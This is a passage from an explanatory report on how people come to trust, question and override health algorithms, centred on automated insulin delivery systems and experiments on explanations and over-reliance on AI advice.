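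Other polls are less favourable. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,000 adults by Verasight, in which 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. The surveys don't show whether the clinician's override explains the gap between Gallup's majority and Yam and colleagues' 30%, because they asked different questions and none of them randomly assigned people to a version with or without a clinician.

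Even if the override does explain the gap, only the clinician can use it. A patient who is comfortable with this arrangement may trust the clinician without trusting the AI at all. That attitude is sensible when someone competent is checking the software, but it doesn't apply to a phone app that nobody checks. Even if the app has an undo button, the user has to notice the mistakes herself.

Clinicians and users also catch different mistakes. Suppose a clinic's software lowers the walker's step goal while she recovers from heart surgery. The walker may not know whether 6,500 steps is safe for a patient like her, but a nurse who reviews the change can tell. The nurse can't see in the data that the wristband slipped off during the night, which the walker can tell. The nurse also can't review every patient's goal each morning, so the walker will usually have to catch errors that last only a day.

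The difference is greatest for people who object to being managed. If the nurse approves the lower goal and the walker can't change it, both the software and the nurse are now managing her. Many patients seem to feel they have little influence over medical AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 53% of adults in the same June survey said they had little or no say in whether a provider uses AI in their care. Of the full sample, 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with what they had. Clinicians can already overrule most of the tools they use, but that evidently hasn't made their patients feel in control.

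Supervision can even reduce a user's control, because the supervisor has to see the data. You and Zhou's prototype gave caregivers a read-only view of the medication record. One of the interviewees who preferred full automation liked that family could monitor the record. The three who preferred confirmation would probably have seen it as another person watching them take their pills.

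## Trust and override in automated insulin delivery

Type 1 diabetes stops the body from making enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the condition must take insulin. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years, while too much causes *hypoglycaemia*, or low glucose, which can leave a person confused or unconscious. Automated insulin delivery systems make many dosing decisions without requiring the user's approval.

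Automated insulin delivery is probably the best-documented case of patients living with an algorithm that acts on their bodies. Users wear the system day and night for months. The sensor that guides the doses also records how well they worked, so users and researchers can check the results much more easily than they could with a step goal.

### The loop and the user's part in it

Control-IQ, which runs on pumps made by Tandem, is one such system. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, describe how it works:

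1. A sensor measures glucose.
2. The algorithm uses the readings and its record of recent insulin to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead.
3. Every five minutes, it can adjust the background flow of insulin. It increases the flow if it predicts glucose above 8.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and reduces it if it predicts glucose below 6.3. At 3.9, it stops the flow.
4. If it predicts glucose above 10.0, it can also give an extra dose, up to once an hour.

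In a *hybrid closed loop*, the user still has to count and enter the carbohydrate in each meal, because insulin from a pump acts too slowly to catch up once glucose starts rising. A *fully closed loop* also handles meals automatically.

An automated insulin delivery system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, too many for anyone to confirm one by one. Users can't undo a dose, but if they disagree with the algorithm, they can add insulin, reduce or stop the next doses, or eat something sugary.

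### Weeks of checking

After a trial of a hybrid closed-loop system, researchers interviewed 32 participants about trust. Participants tried to override the system when they didn't trust it, and found managing their diabetes less work and less stressful when they did. Interviews with the same people before and after they started using a system show a more complicated relationship between trust and overriding than these findings suggest.

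For *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten adults, five teenagers and nine parents of children with diabetes before they used a hybrid closed loop and again three months later. Beforehand, participants expected to check the system often and override it when in doubt. One parent planned to keep their son in sight while the pump was "delivering deadly insulin" into him.

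People checked the automated insulin delivery system closely, typically for several weeks. One adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week. People relaxed as they saw the system make sensible decisions and respond to high and low glucose faster than they could.

Some people came to think that their early overrides had done harm. This system learned each person's insulin needs from the previous few days, and extra doses or snacks could distort what it learned. One parent, who had kept stepping in when their child's glucose seemed to be heading too low, said that things became "a lot better" after they stopped. Stopping may have helped, but the system was also learning during those days, so the child's glucose might have improved anyway.

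Some participants, especially parents and people without regular routines, needed more than good results and gained confidence only after they understood how the algorithm learned. One parent saw a boy's glucose drop during the school holidays and tried to correct it. The parent then learned that the system used about three days of memory, so it needed time to adjust to a new routine. Knowing this, the parent could expect trouble at the start of a holiday without concluding that the system was broken.

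### Overriding a system they trust

Most participants had expected to let the system manage their glucose once they trusted it, but only a minority did. The others kept watching their glucose and sometimes gave themselves extra insulin. For example, one adult who saw glucose rising after eating a cream cake they hadn't counted would take a dose to speed up the correction, knowing that the algorithm would account for it.

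The user knew about the cake, so this override supplied information the algorithm lacked. An anxious user who adds insulin because the algorithm seems slow is acting out of distrust, and may have no extra information to supply. The log would look the same in both cases, as with the walker who restored her goal on two mornings for different reasons.

Users of a simpler tool made the same distinction. *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application* describes an app that calculates insulin doses but leaves users to take them. Four people overrode its doses for specific reasons, such as exercise or snacks, not because they distrusted it. Another trusted the app more than her own calculations and rarely checked its doses. She said she also didn't check the personal ratios used to calculate them, so an outdated ratio could have kept producing wrong doses.

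A display of what the algorithm is doing can help people decide when to step in. In *Obviously, Nothing’s Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, a young Control-IQ user describes looking at a coloured icon before deciding whether to enter a snack. Orange means the pump is reducing insulin, and red means it has stopped delivering it. If the icon turns red and glucose keeps falling, the user eats the snack without entering it, but if glucose starts to rise, the user enters the carbohydrate. The icon helps the user avoid working against the algorithm, although it doesn't explain the algorithm's calculation.

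### Giving the algorithm false information

Sometimes users want more insulin than the algorithm will give. One workaround is to enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten, known as *fake carbs*. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* describes this among women who use open-source systems. When one woman needed more insulin, she first tried changing her settings. If that failed, she added fake carbs because they made the system react "a little more aggressively".

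Some clinicians also recommend entering false carbohydrate amounts. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian diabetes experts, discusses SmartGuard, a system that cuts a meal dose when it predicts low glucose. Users can't switch this feature off, but the statement says they can get around it by entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than they plan to eat, depending on the stage of pregnancy and their insulin sensitivity. For Control-IQ, it advises against relying on false entries and recommends manual corrections at least two to three hours apart.

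Entering more carbohydrate than was eaten can be dangerous. Suppose a woman needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 2 mmol/L. She eats 60 grams but enters 75, so the pump gives her 7.5 units instead of 6. The extra 1.5 units lower her glucose by a further 3 mmol/L. If it would otherwise have settled at 11 mmol/L, it settles at 8, which is an improvement. If it would have settled at 6, it drops to 3, which is dangerously low, unless the algorithm cuts the background insulin in time. Some systems may be slow to do so because the false entry raises their glucose forecast.

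There is little evidence on what fake carbs do to glucose in practice. *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* compared the carbohydrate people entered into their pumps with the carbohydrate they recorded in food diaries. Six months after switching to automatic mode, they entered an average of 230 grams a day but recorded eating 184. Over the same period, their median *time in range*, the share of the day when glucose is between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, rose from 79% to 81%.

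This does not establish that fake carbs caused that rise. Participants may have left food out of their diaries or miscounted, and the automatic mode alone could have improved their glucose. A proper test would compare similar meals with and without fake carbs.

### Boost and Ease-off

People in the 2019 interviews wanted an honest way to tell the system about unusual days. One wished for a button that meant "I'm really busy today. Don't be so harsh." Another Cambridge system, CamAPS FX, has two functions that come close. Ware, Wilinska and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm*, explain how they work:

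- *Boost* increases the insulin that the algorithm delivers by about 35% for a period the user chooses. It switches off early if glucose reaches the target.
- *Ease-off* raises the glucose target and reduces the insulin. It also stops delivery whenever glucose drops below 7.0 mmol/L.

These functions give the user partial control. The user chooses whether to increase or decrease insulin delivery and for how long, but the algorithm still sets the dose. If the algorithm would have delivered 1 unit an hour, Boost raises this to about 1.35. When glucose falls and the algorithm would cut the flow to 0.4, the boosted flow drops to 0.54. A manual dose of 2 units, by contrast, keeps lowering glucose even if glucose falls faster than the user expected.

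Ware and colleagues checked whether Boost led to more hypoglycaemia. They used eight weeks of data from four earlier trials and analysed 76 people, aged 1 to 80, who had at least ten days with Boost and ten without.

| Share of the day | Days with Boost | Days without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.18% | 3.28% |
| Below 3.0 mmol/L | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| In range | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Above 16.7 mmol/L | 2.37% | 0.98% |

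The differences in low glucose were not significant, and the confidence interval for time below 3.9 mmol/L rules out an average increase of more than about one minute a day. Glucose was much higher on Boost days, probably because people used Boost when their glucose was already high.

That makes the safety result harder to interpret, because people might normally have fewer lows on days when their glucose runs high. An equal amount of low glucose could therefore still include some that Boost caused. Ware and colleagues also analysed whole days instead of individual uses, and acknowledge that this could miss delayed lows. A low after midnight, for instance, would count towards the next day. The results are reassuring about Boost as people used it in these trials, but they don't show that it improves glucose control, and they don't cover Ease-off.

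### More information without real results

Schrills and Franke (2023), in *How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?*, tested whether showing more of the information behind a dose changes how people see the algorithm. Eighty people with type 1 diabetes completed an online simulation, and the researchers analysed 70 of them. Each person saw one of three versions:

- The *low* version showed four facts: current glucose, insulin in the body, carbohydrate in the body and physical activity.
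- The *medium* version added four settings, including the glucose target and how strongly the system should correct high glucose.
- The *high* version added four of the algorithm's estimates, including the risk of hypoglycaemia in the next hour and how far one unit of insulin would lower glucose.

Participants looked at 60 calculated doses in four blocks of 15. After each block, they rated how transparent, understandable and predictable the system's information processing was. They also rated their trust. Finally, they tried to predict the system's dose in 20 new cases. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

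| Version | Transparency after 15 cases | Transparency after 60 | Trust after 15 cases | Trust after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.08 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 3.75 |
| Medium | 4.59 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| High | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.33 | 4.29 |

More information led to significantly higher ratings of transparency, but only after 45 cases. Ratings of the high-information version hardly changed, while ratings of the low-information version fell, perhaps because people gradually noticed what was missing. A study with only one block would not have shown this. Ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was didn't differ significantly between versions.

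After 60 cases, trust was also higher with more information, but Schrills and Franke don't report a test of that difference. A simple comparison of the high- and low-information versions, using the published averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.17, so chance could easily account for the difference.

In the prediction task, people with the high version took more than twice as long as those with the low version, but their predictions were not significantly better. People who thought they understood the system better also tended to trust it more, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.85 across the ratings. But their perceived understanding was not significantly related to how well they predicted its doses. Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, warns that more disclosure can produce this mismatch between perceived understanding and performance.

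People's ratings of transparency, understanding and predictability all fell after they tried to predict the doses, so the exercise seems to have made them more realistic. Schrills and Franke suggest asking new users to predict what their system will do, so that they can compare their expectations with its decisions.

Unlike people using a real system, participants in the simulation never saw what happened to anyone's glucose after a dose, so they couldn't judge the algorithm by its results. The simulation also gave them lists of inputs, not a reason for each dose. One participant asked for the most important factors to stand out, and another wanted to know how much insulin was for food and how much was to correct high glucose. Explanations of that kind might have worked better.

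### Fully closed loops

In real use, people can come to trust even a system that no longer requires them to enter meals. Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, interviewed 11 adults who had used such a system for eight weeks. All of them trusted it by the end. Most took a few days to a couple of weeks to adjust, and one carried an old pump as a backup for the first two weeks.

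Users still wanted some influence. All found Boost and Ease-off helpful, although one person used Boost every day and another only once. People used Boost for illness or heavy meals, and Ease-off mainly for exercise. Two wanted to alert the system to large meals so that it could act sooner, though one of them liked being able to leave everything to the algorithm when eating out. Another user asked in a questionnaire for stronger overrides because the system often gave insulin when glucose was already below the target.

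In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues (2025) found similar results among 12 young people aged 13 to 20. Several trusted the system immediately, and others needed up to a couple of weeks. One said they "wouldn't even think about it" most of the time.

In the interviewees' trial, however, glucose was in range only 45% of the time, compared with 32% on participants' usual pumps. This clear improvement gave them good reason to rely on the system, but three interviewees complained that it was slow to bring down high glucose. People seem to judge the algorithm against their own previous results, which can justify using it but not a complete lack of worry.

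Trust had other drawbacks. Some adults and teenagers ate less healthily because they no longer had to account for each meal. Most adults also struggled to resume counting carbohydrate after the trial, and one still sometimes forgot meal doses months later. Someone who has lost these habits will find it harder to take over if the system fails.

### Learning to leave it alone

The 2025 interviews by Lawton and colleagues describe a harder adjustment. The 22 adults interviewed had used Control-IQ for six to twelve months. One resented doses that nobody had requested and "really did fight the machine" for about two months. Another had 35 alarms in one day and was ready to throw the system away.

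Some users continued to interfere with the system after they had seen its benefits. One person had given correction doses for years and still did so "without thinking about it really". Others wanted to keep their glucose in a very narrow range, and one admitted that vanity about the daily percentage played a part. Explaining each dose or improving the algorithm would not necessarily stop a habit like this. Lawton and colleagues recommend training staff to help people change their behaviour.

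Nurses encouraged several participants to trust the system. But most participants had started with settings from their old pumps, and staff had to change them repeatedly before the system worked well. One person's glucose control initially got worse, and staff found errors "across the board", so early distrust was partly justified. Advising users to leave the system alone is reasonable once someone has checked the settings, but before that it could prolong a mistake.

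The training left gaps in participants' understanding. They completed online modules and an hour-long group session, but one forgot the modules as soon as they were over. Many later wanted to know more about how the algorithm worked and when to use exercise mode, often after they had trouble with their glucose while gardening or cycling. People in the 2019 study also said that some information made sense only when they needed it. This supports giving explanations when a problem arises as well as at the start.

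### Do results build trust more than reasons do?

In these interviews, people mostly said they trusted the system because they had watched it handle meals, nights and mistakes. Over time, they stopped checking it. *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, based on interviews with 14 users and 12 partners from an NHS England pilot, also identified trust-building and trial and error as themes.

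Explanations seem to matter most when results are bad. The parent who learned about the system's three-day memory could tell a temporary problem from a broken system, and couldn't have learned this from good results on ordinary days. An explanation may also prevent an override that would make the next few days worse.

The two are difficult to separate, because people need to see the results before they can learn from them. A graph of glucose and insulin gives people evidence that the system works and some idea of how. But more detail isn't always welcome. Five teenagers interviewed for *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* said that seeing their data helped them trust the system but could also overload them and cause stress.

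None of these studies randomly assigned some users to receive better explanations during months of real use. A trial could send a random half of new users a message such as "The system may need three days to adjust to your holiday" when their routine changes. Comparing the two groups' overrides and glucose would show whether the explanation helped or whether users would have learned the same thing from experience.

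### The people missing from the trials

The evidence for growing trust comes mainly from people who volunteered for trials and kept using the system. In the 2019 study by Lawton and colleagues, participants were mostly educated and highly motivated, and all had experience with insulin pumps. Six of the 15 users with diabetes had already taken part in a closed-loop trial. Participants also had a 24-hour helpline and regular contact with staff, which few patients can expect in ordinary care.

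The Control-IQ participants came from ordinary NHS waiting lists, which may help explain why they describe more difficulty. But they also used a different system that needed more manual setup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how participants were selected. They had all used the system for at least six months, so these interviews too left out anyone who gave up in the first few weeks.

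Trust can appear to grow when people who distrust a system stop using it. Suppose 100 people start using a system and 70 trust it. If 25 of the other 30 stop, 70 of the remaining 75 trust it, so the share has risen from 70% to 93% without anyone changing their mind. This can't explain the 2019 findings, because the same people described how their own views had changed, but it could affect any survey that includes only current users.

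Lawton and colleagues report that real-world studies suggest people may be more likely to stop using automated insulin delivery outside trials than in them. Schrills and Franke cite evidence that people whose diabetes was poorly controlled beforehand are especially likely to stop, although they have the most to gain. Some stop because of alarms or faulty equipment, and others may never trust the algorithm. Interviews with people who stopped in the first month would help distinguish between these reasons.

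## Accepting right adjustments and refusing wrong ones

A user can trust an app more and still make worse decisions with it. To detect this, researchers need to know which adjustments were right. They can then calculate the share of right adjustments that people accept, which should be high, and the share of wrong ones they accept, which should be low. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

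Suppose the walking app makes 100 adjustments, of which 80 are right. The developer then adds persuasive reasons, and the walker's decisions change as follows:

| | Without reasons | With persuasive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right adjustments accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong adjustments accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 |
| Total cost of mistakes | 70 | 94 |

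With reasons, her correct decisions (right adjustments accepted plus wrong ones refused) rise from 70 to 78. The total harm from her mistakes also rises if accepting a wrong adjustment is five times as harmful as refusing a right one, as the last row assumes. Without reasons, her 20 mistaken refusals add 20 to the total and her 10 mistaken acceptances add 50, for a total of 70. With reasons, the total is 4 + 90 = 94, so she would do better to switch the adjustments off, which would give a total of 80.

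The reasons led her to accept 16 more right adjustments and 8 more wrong ones. They therefore reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong adjustment does less than twice as much harm as refusing a right one. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong adjustments narrowed from 25 percentage points to 5, because the reasons made her more willing to accept any adjustment. A reason that helped her tell right adjustments from wrong ones would widen the gap.

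Real explanations can have a similar effect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but they also made them more willing to follow the advice whether or not it was correct. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often would improve accuracy even if people got no better at catching its errors.

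### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce over-reliance on AI advice by changing when people saw it. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

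Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, called *cognitive forcing functions*, meant to make them think first. They had to choose their own answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
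|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. About half of the participants could find the right ingredient by themselves, but wrong advice led most of them to choose something else. Overall accuracy was no better with cognitive forcing than with immediate advice. Judging from the averages, when the advice was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. The extra thought seems to have reduced the benefit of good advice, although Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of that difference.

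People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, but not significantly more likely to follow its right advice. A designer who chose between these versions by trust ratings could easily have picked one that led people to accept more errors.

Later research is less encouraging about letting people request advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed advice, right or wrong, more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who didn't ask made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. Overall performance didn't change significantly.

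Deciding first has a different weakness, because it gives people a reason to question the advice only when they disagree with it. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for each of eight short cases and then played them an AI recommendation. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also made them more confident. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't provide the two acceptance rates. But it shows the risk when the user and the software make the same mistake. A walker who wrongly believes she slept badly will be surer of it if a faulty wristband reports the same.

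### Doses, symptoms and medical reports

In an experiment on insulin doses, explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice but did not clearly improve their decisions. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and choose doses with help from a system that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants first practised with feedback, which gave them a chance to learn when the system failed. Some then saw the rule behind each piece of advice, such as the temperature at which the dose would have been different. Others saw two similar past situations, and the rest saw no explanation.

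People followed the advice more often when it was explained with rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) than when it wasn't explained, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions (p = 0.19). The result for rules is borderline and depends partly on excluding one person who had followed only a third of the advice. With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in decisions.

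In *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted these tasks for an experiment with 20 students. Each student decided whether to accept dose adjustments for chronic diseases, with four formats of explanation and with a medical expert who supported the AI, opposed it or gave no opinion.

| | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain-language explanation | 73% |
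| Probability | 78% |
| Similar past cases | 79% |
| Counterfactual | 84% |
| Expert opposed the AI | 64% |
| No expert opinion | 76% |
| Expert supported the AI | 96% |

The counterfactual also received the highest trust ratings, and Tao and colleagues recommend it as promising. But they don't report compliance separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the higher acceptance rate may not be an improvement. The differences in acceptance between formats could also be due to chance (p = 0.06). The counterfactuals described unwelcome outcomes, such as needing more medication after neglecting self-care, and Tao and colleagues think this may have made people more alert. Such a warning could lead someone to accept a wrong dose as easily as a right one.

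The expert's opinion made more difference than the format, but students accepted 64% of the recommendations the expert opposed. That is worrying if the expert was usually right, which the experiment doesn't establish.

Explanations did better in a much larger study. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people classified excerpts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. People whose first judgement was wrong were more likely to correct it when the AI explained its prediction, even if the prediction was also wrong. Genc and colleagues had expected this because a weak argument can make people doubt a conclusion they already share. If so, an explanation can reduce the false reassurance people get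 when the AI agrees with their mistake. The task probably helped too, because participants could compare the AI's reasoning with the text of the report.

People can often spot bad health advice even without an explanation. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms, ten of them right and five wrong. On average, 75% of participants thought a right answer was accurate, and 23% thought a wrong one was. Some errors were harder to spot than others. Only 11% believed the answer that heartburn is never dangerous, but 36% believed the one that blamed a headache with visual disturbance on eye strain or dehydration. The second error is more plausible and therefore more dangerous. Denecke and Gabarron judged which answers were right without checking with a clinician, and every participant saw the answers in the same order.

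People can doubt advice and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants gave lower trust ratings to wrong recommendations than to right ones. They still accepted half of the wrong ones, and they rejected about one in six of the right ones. Judged by trust ratings alone, they would have seemed to handle errors quite well.

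### Reasons that expose a mistake

The mixed results make more sense if an explanation helps people catch errors only when it shows them something they can check. Fok and Weld (2023) make this argument in *In Search of Verifiability* with the example of a maze. An AI says that there is a path to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

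Most explanations don't work like this. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction describes how the software reached its answer, but rarely shows whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld classified published experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the advice. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Among the other 24 comparisons, they found none where the explanation clearly produced such a gain. They made these classifications after the results were known, so the theory still needs testing on new experiments.

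If a walker's wristband slipped and recorded her sleep wrongly, the explanation "Lowered because you slept 4 h 50 min" lets her spot the error, because she knows roughly how long she slept. She has no similar way to check "Lowered because our model predicts low energy."

Fok and Weld think it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes the software's reasoning, as long as it helps the user verify the answer. That works for a maze, where the user can check the path regardless of how the AI found it. A walker can't verify a step goal this way and can only check the information behind it. If the app cites her sleep reading but actually lowered her goal because of her calendar, finding a mistake in the reading wouldn't help her judge whether the new goal was right.

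Showing users the evidence for an adjustment can help them more than arguing for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave people AI-generated answers about science articles, 30% of them wrong. Participants checked the answers against the full article, three relevant passages, or an explanation by a language model. The passages saved time, and people who used them judged the answers about as accurately as those who had the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, as a company might when it wants users to accept an adjustment. In the walking app, a chart of the night's sleep with a gap where the wristband lost contact would probably expose the error better than a well-written paragraph. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments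 with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

An explanation can also state the weakness directly. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers saw pairs of AI-generated answers to general questions, one of higher quality than the other, and said which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. The explanations were truthful and blunt about flaws, such as having no traceable source or covering only one aspect of the topic. This is strong evidence that honest information about quality can help people trust the better answer, but it requires software that can detect when its output is poor. Even with explanations, participants did not prefer the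 better answer in 45% of comparisons, often because the worse one was clearer or more practical.

People don't always check information, even when they can. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed what was missing, but few did. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, displayed AI-written hospital discharge instructions next to the originals, with errors in three places in some versions. In two experiments, with 338 and 563 people, participants trusted correct instructions more than incorrect ones. Putting key passages in bold did not significantly change their trust.

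Some checks are also misleading. In the used-car experiment, people followed the AI more often when they saw that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, although agreement didn't make it more likely to be right. The walking app could mislead the walker in the same way by showing a message that her sleep and heart rate both suggest she is tired. If the two readings come from the wristband that slipped, they are likely to both be wrong.

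### Errors the user can't see

Now suppose the wristband worked and the walker did sleep for 4 hours and 50 minutes, but the developer based the cut of 1,500 steps on people recovering from illness, and it is far too large for her. The adjustment is wrong even though the explanation is true and faithful. Checking the reason could even make matters worse, because the walker would confirm the sleep figure and conclude that the app is reliable.

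Experience may not correct an error like this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Because the AI's mistake affected how they treated patients, it also affected the evidence they saw. The walker's app could create a similar loop. She walks less on days with a lower goal, and the app may count this as confirmation that she was tired.

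People need to know the right answers before they can learn how far to rely on a system. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they received feedback on the correct answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A glucose sensor provides such feedback, but someone using a walking app doesn't find out what her goal should have been.

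Professional knowledge doesn't reliably help people spot wrong explanations. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 44 cardiology residents and specialists saw AI diagnoses of heart tracings with explanations, 40% of which were wrong or partly beside the point. The doctors didn't rate these significantly lower than the correct ones. If cardiologists can miss such errors, a walker is unlikely to find a flaw in a model of fatigue. The developer has to look for these flaws by comparing adjustments with results across many users. The app could at least state its assumption, for instance "This cut is based on people recovering from illness", which the walker can compare with her own situation.

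### When overriding helps and when it harms

The same costs indicate when a user should override. Let q be the probability, given everything she knows, that an adjustment is wrong. Accepting it has an average cost of 5q, and refusing it has an average cost of 1 − q. She should refuse when

5q > 1 − q, or q > 1/6

The user's threshold for accepting an adjustment is the same as the app's threshold for acting without asking. In the invented case, 20% of adjustments are wrong, and the mistakes are serious enough that a user who knows nothing more should refuse them all. An app with that record should ask before making adjustments.

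For each adjustment, q depends on what she knows. It might be 90% if she found the wristband on the floor this morning, or 5% if she remembers lying awake until three. Overrides are most valuable when they add a fact the software can't measure, such as a sore knee, a planned hike or, in insulin delivery, an uncounted slice of cake.

An override is more likely to do harm when the user is reacting to something the software has already taken into account. A walker who raises her evening target because she is behind on her steps may not realise that the app has already scheduled a longer walk for tomorrow. Users are also less reliable judges of their own alertness, and they may know nothing relevant about a drug dose. In these cases, a user's disagreement is weak evidence that the adjustment is wrong.

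Refusing too much advice also does harm, which is easy to overlook in research about over-reliance. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept their own correct diagnosis in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong, but they switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong. The advice therefore corrected 139 diagnoses and spoiled 82, while 1,245 errors that it could have corrected remained.

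Whether the dermatologists were too cautious depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes were equally bad, they would have done much better to accept the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it in these cases, which would have corrected 1,384 diagnoses and spoiled 569. If spoiling a correct diagnosis were five times as bad as leaving a wrong one, always accepting the AI's answer would have done more harm than good, and their caution would seem fairly sensible.

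## What happens when explanations and controls are combined

When an app both explains its adjustments and lets users change them, the two features could strengthen each other, substitute for each other, or have separate effects that add up.

Explanations and controls could strengthen each other because an explanation shows the user what to override. A walker who sees only a step goal of 6,500 may feel that something is wrong without knowing whether to change the goal, switch off the sleep data or tighten the wristband. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), which is about recommending online content, argues that controls are useless to people who don't know which one to use. Controls can also make an explanation worth reading, since a walker who can't change her goal gains little from checking the app's estimate of how long she slept.

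Explanations and controls could replace each other if users mainly want some influence over the app and either feature gives them enough of it. Some people seem to see reasons as part of control. *Health Recommender Systems*, a systematic review, describes a study whose participants wanted more control over recommendations and so asked for more information about the reasons behind them. An undo button may also make reasons less important, since users can reverse a change they dislike without knowing its cause. The combination could even do worse than one feature alone if a reason, an undo button and three settings are more than users want to deal with.

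The effects of explanations and controls would add together if they worked through separate mechanisms. For example, an explanation might make the app seem more competent, while an undo button makes its mistakes less harmful.

### Measuring the interaction

A *two-by-two experiment* can distinguish these possibilities by comparing four versions of an app: one with neither feature, one with only reasons, one with only control, and one with both. The table shows invented average trust ratings out of 5. Only the rating for the version with both features changes from row to row.

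| | Neither | Reasons | Control | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen each other | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | +0.4 |
| Simply add | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Replace each other | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Overload the user | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |

The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one feature changes when the other is present:

interaction = both − control − reasons + neither

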